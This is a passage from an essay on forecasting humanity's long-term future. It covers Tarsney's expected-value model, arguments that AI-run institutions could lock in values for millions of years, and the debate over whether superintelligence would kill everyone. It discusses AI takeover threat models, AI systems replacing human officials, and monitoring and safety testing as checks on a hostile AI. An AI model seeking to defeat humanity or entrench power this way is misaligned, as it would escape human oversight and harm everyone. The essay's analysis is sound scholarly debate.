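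The philosopher William MacAskill applies similar reasoning to extinction in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. On those estimates, preventing human extinction mostly affects which civilisation occupies our part of the universe, since one probably would either way.

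To put numbers into the model, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is reducing the risk of human extinction, for instance through research on new pathogens. He chose most of the values to be unfavourable to longtermism.

| Quantity | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|
| Increase in humanity's chance of surviving the next 1,000 years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
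| Start of the far future and of settlement in space | The year 3022 |
| Speed of settlement | A tenth of the speed of light |
| Value of civilisation on Earth | 6 billion years of healthy life per year |
| Value of each settled star | 300 million years of healthy life per year |
| End of the period considered | 100 trillion years |

The tiny increase in the first row comes from assuming that if everybody worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, they could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work.

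With these values, reducing the risk of extinction does more expected good than public health if r is below about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. The result is very sensitive to r because the volume of settled space grows with the cube of time. The total value is then roughly proportional to:

∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴

A rate ten times lower makes the total 10,000 times larger, at least while the settlers are still spreading through the Milky Way. If humans never leave the solar system, r has to be below about one event in 83 million years. That is very demanding, but it depends on the pessimistic first row. If $1 million could reduce the risk by one in ten billion and the solar system supported 100 times as much value as Earth does now, a rate of one event every 170 years would be low enough.

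Nobody knows r, the yearly rate at which differences are wiped out, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty favours longtermism. Suppose we think r is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.000001. The chance that a difference survives is then about 68% after 1,000 years, 50% after 10,000 and 45% after 100,000. It falls so little after 10,000 years because a difference that has lasted that long almost certainly faces the lower rate. If we instead knew that r was halfway between the two, the chance of surviving 100,000 years would be practically zero.

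He therefore gives a credence of one in a thousand to large-scale settlement of space and, if that happens, one in a thousand to r being 0.000001 or lower. Those figures alone make the expected benefit of reducing extinction risk at least 47 times that of public health. He concludes that longtermism survives the objection for people who simply maximise expected value, but that the case for it may depend on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits. He also sees some reason to care about the next thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

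We can learn little from the calculation about how predictable the far future is. The $1 million almost certainly makes no difference to humanity's survival, but its expected value is high because so much would be gained if it did.

### How lock-in could make a difference last

Tarsney keeps the rate r constant partly because people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the dangers we now worry about most, and our descendants may discover others. But r could fall a long way if *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) is right that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

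They call a feature of the world locked in when its long-term outcome was once notably uncertain and far fewer outcomes remain possible. If eight constitutions were equally likely to prevail and one then took hold permanently, the uncertainty would fall from 3 bits to zero.

Regimes have fallen because rulers died, soldiers changed sides, foreigners invaded or new technology favoured different values. Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution run by AI systems could remove each of these causes. It would store its founders' values in digital minds and keep copies in many places. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of recording a particular bit wrongly, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of nine is wrong about once in 80 million times.

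Even with accurate storage, AI systems that keep learning might gradually change their goals. To guard against this, the institution could restart an original version whenever an important decision came up and ask it to judge its successors' proposals. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the American constitution. AI systems would also watch for rivals and replace the human soldiers and officials who might rebel. With the support of most of the world's economic and military powers, the institution might then last until it met a stronger alien civilisation or ran out of usable resources.

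The argument requires only AI of about human level, but superintelligence could strengthen it by speeding up the necessary inventions and anticipating threats. An institution would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, and each later period, though twice as long, carries half the risk of the one before. Their chance of never losing power would be about 81%. If the risk instead stayed at 10% per decade, they would have about one chance in 38,000 of lasting 1,000 years.

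MacAskill adds that power could stay in the same hands even without a world government. If defenders could easily hold a star system against any attacker, whoever claimed it first might keep it indefinitely. The distribution of power when people began to settle space could then persist for as long as civilisation did.

He uses a roulette wheel to answer the objection that history has always been in flux. The ball moves wildly while the wheel spins but always comes to rest, and likewise past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval. The comparison also shows why lock-in would not help today's forecasters. Even if they are sure the ball will stop, before the spin they have 5.2 bits of uncertainty about which of the 37 pockets it will land in. Accidents on the traveller's journey cancel out because she has only one destination, but when there are 37, a slight difference in the throw can decide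 the result for good.

Lock-in could therefore make the future after it much easier to predict while making the events before it matter more. Which country leads in AI when such an institution becomes possible might matter for millions of years. On Bostrom's track hypothesis, too, the main uncertainty is which track the future will take.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, which is a more moderate estimate than the talk of trillions of years suggests. If the standard deviation is 100 units now, it would be about 82 in 2100, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

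Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. Their plan requires AI systems that reliably have the goals their builders intend. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this, although they expect enough time and effort to solve the problem. They also accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals its founders could not later change. People who thought for long enough might also reach similar conclusions about what is good, in which case their starting values would matter less and the contingencies of this century would cancel out.

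Removing one known cause of change may also prevent less change than expected. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. Other causes remove dictators first, so lock-in would require preventing nearly all causes of change at once.

Causes that nobody has thought of are even harder to rule out. Even at a rate of 0.000001 a year, an institution has only a 37% chance of surviving a million years, and no human institution has lasted long enough to provide evidence about rates that low. Popper's argument also applies, since nobody can list the discoveries that might upset the arrangement. MacAskill replies that upheavals from new technology would end once people had discovered essentially everything there was to discover. That would answer Popper, but only for an institution that survived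 until then. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* counts lock-in among the weakest points of a series that relied on it, and calls the series' main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more confident. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they forecast that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, every human being will die, though they don't claim to know how. The introduction distinguishes hard calls, which nobody can make reliably, from easy calls, which a forecaster can make by looking at them in the right way.

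Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples. Nobody can predict which lottery numbers you will choose or which will be drawn, but you will almost certainly not win. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, the uncertainty is nearly 24 bits for the draw but only about two millionths of a bit for whether your ticket will win.

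Yudkowsky and Soares consider the date of superintelligence hard to predict. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, they point out that when the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Someone can be the first to see that a technology is possible without knowing when it will arrive. Their forecast that someone will eventually build whatever physics allows is close to Bostrom's conjecture, though they add that people will use the capability.

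The lottery forecast works because we know how the numbers are drawn and that nearly every draw makes the ticket lose. To forecast extinction the same way, we would need to know that nearly every goal a superintelligence might acquire would lead to it. We cannot establish this by counting the possible goals, because developers do not choose one at random. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training often produces goals its designers did not intend. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet their descendants came to crave ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with similarly strange goals would have little use for humans.

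Kraus (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the outcome depends on contingencies as much as the route does. He asks how hard it is to give an AI system the intended goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. He doubts the comparison with evolution, because no engineer could pause evolution, examine the results and change the process. A hostile system might face tighter security, other AI systems monitoring it, and billions of capable agents with reasons to stop it.

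Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. If such a death required three things to happen, their probabilities would have to average about 99.8%, each given the ones before it. If each probability were 90%, the combined probability would be 73%.

This calculation can make the forecast look weaker than it is, because a single step may have many routes. Quirk notes that a superintelligence needs only one way of defeating humanity to work. If it had ten independent ways, each with a 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time. Contingencies cancel out within such a step, since blocking one route leaves the others. But this applies only to whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity, which Quirk agrees it could. Quirk is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to.

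Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on gradual improvement because engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. Kraus questions whether weak and dangerous systems are so sharply divided. If abilities grow step by step, each generation of AI could help make the next one safer. The answer depends partly on how different a superintelligence is from its predecessors and partly on how quickly companies move from one generation to the next, so both inherent unpredictability and intervening variables matter.

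Kraus also finds the world around the AI unrealistic in the book's fictional takeover. The story's AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, but its developers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful rules for AI. By the time a real AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, METR staff had worked inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had compared forecasts of its models' misbehaviour with what happened after release. Kraus was right about the safety testing, whether or not such checks would be enough for a superintelligence.

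The book predicts extinction only if superintelligence is built, and it calls for an international treaty to prevent that. In a passage Quirk quotes, it says that people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything were right about the danger but wrong about "humanity's ability to decide not to die". The probability of extinction therefore depends on politics, even for someone who accepts the book's whole argument. If there is a 30% chance that a treaty will permanently prevent superintelligence, a person who is 99.5% sure of the book's prediction should put the chance of extinction by superintelligence at no more than about 70%.
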